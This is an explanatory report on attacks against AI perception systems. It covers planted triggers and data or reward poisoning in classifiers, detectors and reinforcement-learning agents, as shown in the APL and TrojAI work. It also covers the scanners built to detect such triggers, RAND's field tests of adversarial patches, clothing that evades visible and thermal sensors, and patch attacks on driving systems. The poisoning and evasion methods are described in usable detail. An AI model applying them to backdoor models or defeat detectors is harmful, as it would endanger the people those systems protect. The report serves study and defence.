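An adversarial patch exploits weaknesses that a finished model happens to have, so the attacker must compute the pattern carefully and usually print it large. An attacker who can influence training has an easier job, because the model can learn to react to almost any pattern, even a small, innocent-looking one. Researchers call a model with such a trigger "trojaned" or "backdoored".

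### The bull's-eye and the teddy bear

Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL planted a trigger in a common object detector by adding images of people wearing a bull's-eye pattern, labelled "teddy bear", to its training data. Drenkow and colleagues report that the trained model then identified people wearing the pattern as teddy bears. It still correctly identified people without the pattern, as well as a chair with a bull's-eye on it. One researcher did this within hours, according to APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*.

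The attack needs no special mathematics, because ordinary training does the work. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, and the poisoned images are simply more examples:

minimise over θ: average over clean (x, y) of L( model θ's output for x, y ) + average over people x of L( model θ's output for x with the trigger, "teddy bear" )

The two terms barely conflict, since ordinary images contain no bull's-eyes and a large network has enough spare capacity to satisfy both. An attacker can confine the effect to people by also putting the pattern on other objects and labelling those correctly. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) used this technique to build test models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a programme on planted triggers run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

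APL's trigger was a real object in front of a camera, whereas most academic work at the time inserted triggers into image files. The demonstration shows that a physical trigger can work, but Drenkow and colleagues give no success rate and no results for different distances or angles.

### Why accuracy tests miss the fault

Suppose an army tests a detector on 10,000 labelled images, none of which shows a person with a bull's-eye, and it gets 9,400 right, an accuracy of 94.0%. A second detector that has the bull's-eye trigger but otherwise behaves identically would also score 94.0%, even if its trigger worked every time.

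The test is also unlikely to expose the trigger by chance. If the trigger occurs naturally in one image in 100,000, a test of 10,000 images has about a 10% chance of including at least one such image (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000). Even then, it would add only one error to the 600 that the testers already expect.

TrojAI's documentation lists rarity as a condition for a successful attack, because a trigger that is common in normal use would be discovered. A tester who suspected a trigger would have to guess both its pattern and the kind of object it works on.

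### Triggers that resemble ordinary data

A trigger that already occurs in the world is less conspicuous in training images than one that looks out of place, such as a bull's-eye worn by people who are labelled as teddy bears. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the hypothetical example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has taught to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The attacker can do this by relabelling some images that already show the patch, without editing any. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work that used a particular T-shirt as a trigger to make a detector miss people.

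TrojAI's test models included several other kinds of trigger. One set of overhead images used a red X beside a parked aircraft, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Some triggers were colour filters over the whole image, such as a sepia tone, so a defender has no patch to find. Others were in the background and affected every object of one category in the scene.

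An attacker can leave all the labels correct, as in the 2008 attack on spam filters. Reese and colleagues did this to models that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 features, such as the page count. They picked between 3 and 30 influential features and set them to chosen values in some of the harmless files, without changing their labels. The model learned to treat that combination of values as a sign of a safe file, which makes a malicious file with the same values more likely to get through.

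### Triggers in agents that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent trains by acting in a simulation and adjusting its policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward. It has no labelled images to poison, so the attacker changes the rewards instead.

In one of TrojAI's tests, the agent must cross a grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. Reaching the goal at step t of a permitted T earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/T, or 0.82 at step 20 of 100. In poisoned runs, which contain a trigger, the agent earns its reward for entering the lava instead. After training on a mixture of clean and poisoned runs, it heads for the goal unless the trigger is present, in which case it heads for the lava.

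The first version of this trigger altered the numbers in the agent's observation, which in the field would require tampering with the signal between the sensor and the model. A later version used a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that rarely appeared by chance in the grid's random layout. To activate this kind of trigger, an attacker only has to arrange the agent's surroundings.

A third test involves something closer to a military vehicle, a simulated wheeled robot that uses laser ranging to steer towards a target and away from an obstacle while bystanders wander about. When the bystanders flank or tail it in a set formation, the robot pursues the obstacle. The simulation made this easier than it would be in reality, because the sensor reported targets, obstacles and bystanders on separate channels, so the robot did not have to tell them apart.

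### A place in the supply chain

Kiran Karra of Johns Hopkins APL says an attacker's two main opportunities are pretrained models bought from third parties and training data from elsewhere.

Poisoning training data can be cheap. Large image collections are often spread over many web domains, some of which expire. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 talk in which Will Pearce pointed out that an attacker could buy an expired domain and serve altered images to every developer who still downloads from it. They also cite attacks that succeeded with as little as 0.005% of the training data poisoned, or 50 images in a million.

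Object detectors seem to be harder to poison this way. *BadDet+* found that existing attacks still failed in some cases even with a much larger share of poisoned data. Its own attack adds a penalty to the loss function, which only someone who controls the training can do. Planting a trigger in an agent usually requires similar control, since the attacker must change the rewards. An attacker who supplies the finished model is therefore better placed to plant a trigger in either kind of system than one who supplies only some of the data.

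An attacker could download a popular model, train a trigger into it and upload it again under a similar name. The trigger can survive when the buyer adapts the model to a new task. Insiders already have access, and Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's model training. In each case, the attacker must later get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment.

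Nobody is known to have carried out a complete hidden-trigger attack outside a laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and tests using TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only modestly reassuring, because those methods miss some triggers.

### Searching a finished model

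Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed the best-known early method. For each category t, the software looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of other things to t:

minimise over m and p: average over x of L( model's output for (1 − m)·x + m·p, t ) + λ · size of m

Here p is the pattern, m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. In a clean model, every category should need a fairly large mask. A planted trigger is a shortcut to its category, so that category needs a much smaller one. If nine categories need about 100 pixels each and the tenth needs 12, the tenth is suspect.

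The method worked poorly at first. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) tried it on handwritten-digit models with planted triggers, and it found anomalies about 18% of the time. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the method cannot deal with triggers of varied size, shape and location. APL's bull's-eye works only on people, so a search that averages over all kinds of object could easily miss it.

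Searching every pair of categories closes that gap but takes far longer. A model with 80 categories has 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs, and an object detector also has thousands of candidate boxes. Several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, built by a Purdue University team in the programme, scanned one in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising pairs and boxes early.

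Methods that reconstruct the trigger in this way are called trigger inversion. TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, computes statistics of the model's weights, such as their extremes and averages, without running the model on any input. A classifier trained on known clean and triggered models then uses these statistics to flag suspicious models. This is fast and works best on small models, because in large ones the trace of a trigger is hard to detect among the other weights.

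### How well the scanners work

For TrojAI, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers. Research teams submitted scanners to detect the triggered models, and NIST ran these scanners on models the teams had never seen. The main score, AUC, is the probability that a scanner rates a random triggered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect scanner scores 1.0. The table shows the best trigger-inversion results in seven of the rounds.

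| Models scanned | Round | Size of test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Agents in a random lava grid | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
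| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

This is a large improvement on 2020, but the scores overstate how reliable a scanner's alarms would be where few models have triggers. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of triggered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where half the models had triggers, nine in ten of its alarms would be correct. Among 10,000 models of which only 10 have triggers, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

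Some of the false alarms would point to real weaknesses. Clean models also learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A buyer who only wants to know whether a model is safe may not care whether someone planted the weakness, but this will matter to a buyer deciding whether to trust the supplier.

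The perfect score on language models also depended on reliable triggers. NIST had accepted only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tested the four scanners with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the median loss was under 0.05. An attacker might well accept a trigger that sometimes fails if it is harder to find.

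### What each defence needs

TrojAI focused on defences that work without the training data, because organisations that acquire a model from someone else often cannot see that data. Even developers who have the data may be unable to check a billion items.

| Defence | Original training data | Access to the model | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking data sources and labels | Needed | None | – |
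| Weight analysis | Not needed | Weights | Similar models known to be clean or triggered |
| Trigger inversion | Not needed | Usually weights | Usually some clean examples |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | Not needed | Outputs, sometimes internal activity | Clean examples |
| Retraining to remove a trigger | Not needed | Weights | A small set of clean examples |

An army that buys a model without its weights or training data can do little beyond screening inputs. It could require the weights in the contract, or rely on an outside laboratory that has them. SIGNAL Media reports that Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, would like to see such a laboratory certify AI models before the government buys them.

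Removing a trigger is harder than finding one, because the repair can damage the model. TrojAI scored repairs by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. In the image round, pruning weights scored 0.52. The best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). It compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 clean ones and corrects the difference. But learning to make these corrections required 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known triggers, and a defender facing a new kind of attack would have no such collection. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain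 that a repaired model is clean.

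## RAND's study of whether such attacks are practical in war

The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether an enemy could make an army's models fail in a war, and whether the enemy would have any reason to try. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the study. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues finished the research in August 2021 and published it in 2022 as *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They asked which attacks an enemy could carry out, what knowledge and resources these would take, how effective they would be, and whether a system with several kinds of sensor would defeat them.

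RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide something from a military AI system are possible in theory but infeasible in most cases, and that older methods of concealment are cheaper, more practical and often more effective.

In the study's scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio. AI sifts the data because people can look at only a small part of it, and analysts check whatever the AI flags. The enemy tries to avoid being flagged.

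### How much the attacker has to know

The team trained a small network on CIFAR-10's ten categories of pictures and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Without an attack, the network classified 73% of the pictures correctly.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
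| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would get 10% right, so even the attacker who knew nothing did nearly as much damage as the one who had the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues call the attack without any knowledge black-box, but this report calls it hidden-box. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy rose only to 20%.

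One reason for caution, the RAND researchers suggest, is that CIFAR-10's pictures are so uniform that the attacker's stand-in model may have turned out very similar to the original. The attacker could also edit every pixel. Still, the result is an odd basis for their advice to keep training data and model details secret, since they acknowledge in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker only minor advantages in this experiment.

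The team also tried two defences. In one, it split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. With less data, each model was weaker, and the hidden-box attack cut accuracy to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. In the other, it shuffled each image's pixels in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but cut the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

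### A Jeep in the desert

For the main field test, the team drove a Jeep around a property in Kern County, California, while a drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres up. They fixed printed patches up to 1.2 metres square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The detector was Faster R-CNN. They had adapted three versions of it to overhead views, using satellite images, aerial photographs of cars and drone pictures of a Humvee.

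The patches had worked well in digital form. Zhang and colleagues write that detection rates fell to nearly zero, but they measured mAP, which false alarms also lower. The team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, also reports recall, a score based on the share of real vehicles the model finds. With the larger patch, the Humvee model's mAP fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but its recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch had caused many false detections but mostly had not hidden the Humvee. It did hide cars from the model trained on aerial photographs, lowering recall from 0.62 to 0.01, while a random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.38.

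The printed patches did much worse. In the technical paper, the researchers report that they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. In the RAND report, they describe some effect at about 30 metres, where the detector identified the Jeep as two objects. The two accounts are compatible if this doesn't count as working, since an operator looking for the Jeep would find two boxes on it nearly as useful as one.

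The researchers suspect that changes in scale caused the failure. Printing alone doesn't explain it, because close-up phone pictures of the patches still produced false detections. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. A patch that sensitive might work when the drone is 20 metres up but fail at 22.4 metres. The team averaged over viewing conditions for only one of its eight patches, by randomly varying the patch's size, and saw no noticeable improvement.

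The desert test is therefore weak evidence about more carefully designed patches. Du and colleagues' site-specific patches did better on real cars, but Shrestha and colleagues' decal, designed for many views, almost always failed when printed. RAND's scepticism has held up fairly well for distant cameras.

Zhang and colleagues considered aircraft watching from much farther away, at some 250 kilometres. They estimate that an attacker might then need patches the size of a football field, too large to use on moving vehicles. They add that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still find the vehicle once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for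 much longer.

### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through vegetation. An attacker has to alter those echoes to change the image. The team simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap three-sided shapes that show up as bright spots. They added one 30 centimetres wide to the centre of each vehicle in a set of composite radar images, and the detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors placed at random in the scene had no effect.

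After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. They judged the tactic poor because the defender can retrain the detector and the bright spots attract attention. But they tested the retrained detector with reflectors in the same central position as before, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against a new arrangement.

To study intercepted radio, the team attacked a system that identifies people by their voices, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. They compared a designed attack that adds faint computed noise with three crude changes.

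| Change to the recording | Average accuracy in identifying the speaker |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Designed noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% significantly degraded speaker identification, and people could not hear the difference. This test was the study's only direct comparison of a designed attack with ordinary manipulation, and it was unfair because the attack was designed to fool speech-to-text software. The team confirmed that it could do that every time. In one clip, people heard "we plan on retreating" but the software transcribed "continue forward". The attack's weaker results against speaker identification are little evidence of how well an attack designed for that purpose would work.

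The designed noise stopped working once the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio. But Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition that needs only queries and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. They caution that such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Even so, they think attacks on audio systems could be approaching operational relevance, which is less sceptical than their overall conclusion.

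### What the study left out

Zhang and colleagues studied only concealment. They left out decoys, which make a model report things that aren't there, although their own patches produced false detections more reliably than any other effect. They also left out attacks delivered through a computer network, reasoning that an intruder with such access could do worse than alter pixels. They ran no experiments on poisoned training data or fielded military systems. All their models were publicly available or trained on public or in-house data.

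The football-field estimate is for long-range surveillance and doesn't apply to small attack drones. These have to come close to their targets, and at short range a patch fills more of the picture.

### How far a second sensor helps

The team did not run an experiment on their fourth question, whether using several sensors together defeats an attack. They argued that it probably would, because attacks were "currently limited to a single modality", meaning one kind of sensor. For example, a printed patch that fools a camera does not affect a radar.

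How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose an attack defeats a camera 80% of the time and a thermal sensor 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases. Otherwise, the figure could range from zero, if the sensors never fail together, to 10%, if the thermal sensor fails only when the camera does.

| The system reports a target when | Target stays hidden, if failures are independent | Possible range |
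|---|---|---|
| either sensor detects it | 8% | 0–10% |
| both sensors detect it | 82% | 80–90% |

With these numbers, the rule for combining the sensors' reports matters far more than whether the sensors are independent. If the system requires both sensors to agree, adding the thermal sensor makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed than against the camera alone. A designer might still choose that rule to limit false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a target in 5% of empty scenes, the system gives false alarms in 9.75% of them when it accepts either report and in 0.25% when it requires both.

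A majority vote among three sensors can fail in the same way. If the example also includes a radio receiver and the target keeps radio silence, the receiver never detects it. The camera and the thermal sensor must then both detect the target to form a majority, so it again stays hidden 82% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against simple voting, citing a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car with laser ranging, radar and a camera killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. It discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The researchers recommend that a system keep a running record of the objects around it and match every new detection to that record, whatever the current label. The crash supports that advice, but because it involved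 no attack, it doesn't show whether combining sensors would stop one.

### Attacks on two sensors at once

The claim that attacks are limited to one kind of sensor now looks weak. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a 2021 attack in which 3D-printed objects evaded every tested detector that combined a camera with laser ranging. A 2024 study used a single object to attack camera, laser ranging and radar together.

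*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest physical test, which used a shirt and trousers made from printed fabric and thin aluminium film. The print targets visible-light cameras, and the film targets thermal sensors because it looks different from body-warmed fabric in thermal images. Each 25-millimetre square of the pattern is either printed or covered in film, and the researchers optimised the print and the film together. Five volunteers wore the clothes indoors and outdoors, 2 to 15 metres from the cameras and at every angle. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer.

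| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the two images at the start | 15% | 16% | 74% |
| Merges them partway through the network | 20% | 22% | 77% |
| Merges the two sets of detections | 15% | 15% | 79% |
| Camera only | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| Thermal only | 12% | 10% | 64% |

The fused detectors did worse than the separate ones, but fusion may not be the cause, because the underlying models also differ. If the two separate detectors fail independently, the chance of evading both is 39% (61% times 64%). Otherwise, it could be anywhere from about 26% to 61%, depending on how often they fail together. This multiplication doesn't apply to a detector that merges its inputs inside a single network. An attacker who knows such a network can compute gradients for both images at once and adjust them together.

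In the physical tests above, the attacker knew the detectors. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues also designed one pattern against all these types together, and it evaded four detectors unknown to the attacker in 76% to 99% of cases. Patterns designed on one of the fused detectors had almost no effect on the pair of separate camera and thermal detectors, so an attack may fail if the attacker guesses the wrong type of fusion.

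*MEC-Patch* (2026) describes patches built from materials chosen for both their colour and the heat they radiate. The attack in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) shifts the infrared evidence away from the visible object, so the two no longer line up in the way the detector relies on. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that evaluators should test coupled sensors together, because an attack's success against a colour camera may reveal little about how it would perform against a fused system.

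These results undermine RAND's general argument more than its specific scenario. Clothing that works at 15 metres is no evidence that an attack would work against a camera, an imaging radar and a radio receiver searching from far away. An attacker would still have to defeat all three sensors, which rely on very different physics.

### Tyres, stripes and a cardboard box

RAND's claim that ordinary concealment works as well and more cheaply is plausible, but the study hardly tested it. The team never filmed the Jeep under a camouflage net or repainted, and they acknowledge in the technical paper that the comparison would be worth making. Field reports help a little, if one separates what people saw from what they inferred about the model.

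Satellite images from 2023 show car or aircraft tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this purpose as confirmed by the US military. Its evidence is a remark by Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, that tyres on the wings make it hard for "a lot of computer vision models" to recognise a plane. The remark is about models in general and doesn't establish what Russian commanders intended or whether any missile missed. The outlet's earlier report, *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown. Some observers thought the tyres might give physical protection against drones. The missiles compare an infrared image with a stored library, which doesn't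 require a trained neural network.

Photographs from 2026 show Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white paint over their dark green, in zebra stripes or a leaf-like swirl, according to The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI Enabled Drones*. The explanation that the paint is meant to confuse AI-guided drones comes from pro-Russian bloggers and outside experts, according to a France 24 article reposted as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas gives a likely mechanism in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026): the trucks no longer resemble the pictures the model learned from. In the France 24 article, an analyst at RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the paint's effect depends heavily on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras.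 None of these reports compares how often drones hit striped and plain trucks.

The best-known case was a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A squad of Marines walked around in front of a detection robot for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot unseen. Phil Root of DARPA told the author Paul Scharre that it detected none of them, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

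Scharre argues that the model had learned what walking people look like and the Marines' approaches did not match that pattern. This fits the story, but Root's account does not include the model's scores or a control, such as Marines who walked up normally on the same day. With only eight attempts, a robot that detected 31% of such approaches would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. Scharre also cautioned that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

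If these explanations are right, ordinary deception works because the disguise is unfamiliar to the model, and the defender can counter it by retraining the model on that disguise. Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly, and Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that AI experts said much the same. Moore worried about the speed of retraining, since an enemy can replace tyres with something else the day after a six-month retraining effort ends. Zhang and colleagues had similarly expected designed attacks to work only once if the defender noticed them. However, a model that misses a target raises no alarm, so the defender may not notice for some time.

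### What a designed pattern might add

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in IEEE Spectrum that designed attacks are a different kind of threat from ordinary deception. He wrote that no ordinary deception would make a human intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle, as a classifier did with a patterned model turtle. People could often catch such absurd errors, but they can't check all the data that surveillance systems process, so the errors could distort commanders' understanding of events unnoticed.

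This argument is stronger for false identifications than for concealment. A commander who doesn't know about a truck is in the same position whether a net or a computed pattern hid it. But a falsely identified missile launcher could provoke an attack, and a designed pattern gives the enemy some control over which mistake the model makes. RAND excluded false detections, so its conclusions don't apply to this part of Danks's argument.

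*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps master's thesis, argues for using such attacks offensively. Troops normally fire at an enemy to make him take cover, but a machine feels no fear, so Strom recommends that the United States invest in deceiving enemy machines' algorithms. His experiments used only simulated data, and his reasoning supports deceiving machines with cardboard boxes as much as with computed patterns. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that the US Army is now making deception a primary task for its uncrewed platforms.

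The clothing test is the best evidence that design improves concealment. A random arrangement of fabric and film did no better than ordinary clothes, while the designed arrangement made detectors miss the wearer 52 to 64 percentage points more often. The materials are cheap, and the wearer can keep moving, which is harder under a box. But the test did not compare the design with a serious attempt to hide, such as a thermal cloak or military camouflage. Settling the question of cost would require filming the same target bare, under a net, in striped paint and in a designed pattern, with the same sensors, then repeating the test after the defender had retrained the detectors.

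## Attacks on moving vehicles and tracking drones

Most of the tests described so far ended with a model's output. On a vehicle or drone, other software decides how to act on that output, and the resulting movement changes the camera's next images. A test that includes this cycle is called closed-loop. In such tests, many attacks that badly degrade a detector do not change the vehicle's behaviour, while some small errors cause a crash every time.

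### From a missed object to a wrong movement

In a conventional driving system, an object detector passes its detections to a tracker, which links them over time so that the system can keep tracking an object that the detector misses in one or two frames. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

An error can stop at any of these stages. The tracker can bridge a short gap in detections, the object may not affect the plan yet, and the controller can reject a command outside safe limits. A separate emergency brake may override them all. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also describe end-to-end models that turn camera images directly into driving actions, which leaves fewer places to catch an error.

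Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how well the later stages of a driving system compensate for detection errors. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective pattern had a 71% success rate against its detector, but at 25, 30 and 35 mph the car never ran a stop sign.

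Distance explains much of this. One pattern cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% at 20 to 25 metres, but only from 100% to 90% at 15 to 20 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker detected the sign before the car needed to start braking.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLOv2, found no signs beyond 20 metres even without an attack. Its average miss rate for unaltered signs, calculated the same way, was 66%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

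When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the patterns to account for braking distance and the sign's apparent size on a real road, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points. The later stages therefore protect much less well against an attacker who plans for them.

Commercial cars seem to have a further safeguard, a memory for signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding patterns on four popular car models. Across 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect in 28 and worked every time in two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

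The researchers found that such cars commonly store a sign once they have detected it and keep it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must then succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it. A false sign has to fool the camera only once:

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here n is the number of moments. At any one moment, p is the chance that the camera misses the real sign and q is the chance that it accepts the false one. With 20 moments, a pattern with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each moment succeeds on 12% of approaches, while a false sign with a 10% chance of being accepted at each moment succeeds on 88%. These figures assume independent errors, which is as unrealistic here as in RAND's frame-by-frame calculation, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, memory helps an attacker who wants the vehicle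 to react to something that isn't there.

### When worse detection changes the driving

Papers on adversarial patches against driving systems mostly report a drop in mAP, which is a poor guide to whether a car would stop. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that a patch may split the box around a pedestrian into several pieces or shrink it to the upper body. Both lower the mAP, but a car would probably still brake for the partial box.

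The researchers reasoned that a car would brake for a person even if the detector's box covered only part of them, so they counted an attack as successful only if at least one person in the image had no box touching them. In one test, a patch designed on YOLOv2 cut YOLOv3's mAP to 16%, measured against the model's own output on unaltered images. Yet in half the images, every person still had a box on at least part of them. The researchers tested only detectors, so their reasoning about braking is untested.

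In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used adversarial patches to cut detectors' average mAP on everyday photographs to 28%, compared with 50% for a plain white patch. They also put patches on trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, but only ran detectors on the resulting images, so they did not measure how often the patches change a car's behaviour.

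In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on a simulated car while it was driving. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower, printed it on pedestrians' shirts and removed the real stop sign from a junction. When one pedestrian stood at the junction, the car's model detected a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 for a plain shirt, but the car did not stop for it in any of 10 runs. It also never stopped when two pedestrians stood together, each wearing half the pattern. When the two walked alongside the car, keeping the pattern in view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

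The researchers conclude that an error must persist to change how the car drives. Their evidence for this is better than their evidence that the designed pattern works. Two walkers wearing the unaltered flower stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two in plain shirts stopped it in 1. If the designed pattern added nothing to the flower, a result at least this favourable to the pattern would still occur about one time in three. The choice of driving agent also matters. The researchers used the only one of the 27 available that stopped properly for real stop signs.

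*Off the Rails* (2026) tests attacks on end-to-end planners using recorded drives. It reports that on one drive, a designed patch raised one planner's collision rate from 8.3% to 25.0%, while a random texture left collision rates unchanged. Over all the drives, the collision rate was 13.6% with the patch, compared with 38.4% for direct editing of each frame.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of errors that reach the planner. They tested OpenPilot, driver-assistance software with over 10,000 users, in a simulator. They inserted errors of the size that patches had caused in earlier studies, rather than showing the software patches. Some errors made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, and others changed the predicted curve of the road by 3%. Without safeguards, all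 the attacked runs ended in an accident.

The table shows the share of these accidents that various safeguards prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False curve | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency brake relying on the deceived model | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

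An independent sensor is decisive against false distances, but it helps much less when the car is steering out of its lane. When both errors occurred at once, results were worse with the driver, brake and command limits together than with the driver alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the brake taking priority and overriding the driver's attempt to steer back.

These results don't measure how often a patch would produce such errors. Even without any inserted error, the car driven by the software crashed 12 times in 120 runs, so the attack did not cause every accident. Ten of those crashes happened when the car ahead stopped suddenly.

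### Thirteen seconds on a small vehicle

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) reported attacks on real hardware. The measurements come from a Yahboom X3, a small wheeled robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. It has one camera and no other sensor to check the camera's input against. A ResNet-18 network takes the lower half of each frame and predicts a point on the road to aim for, and the point's horizontal position sets the steering.

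Each run lasted 13 seconds, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The team made ten runs for each attack and ten more without one. For most attacks, they assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. The exception was an attack that used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track.

The software logged each frame's timestamp, the model's output, the steering and speed commands, the processing time and any dropped frames. The researchers used these logs to calculate how far the steering departed from its normal average, how much longer each frame took to process and how far the frame rate fell.

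| Class | Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 | – | – |
| Altered images | One gradient step | 0.27 | 24% | 21% |
| Altered images | Ten gradient steps | 0.42 | 3,360% | 69% |
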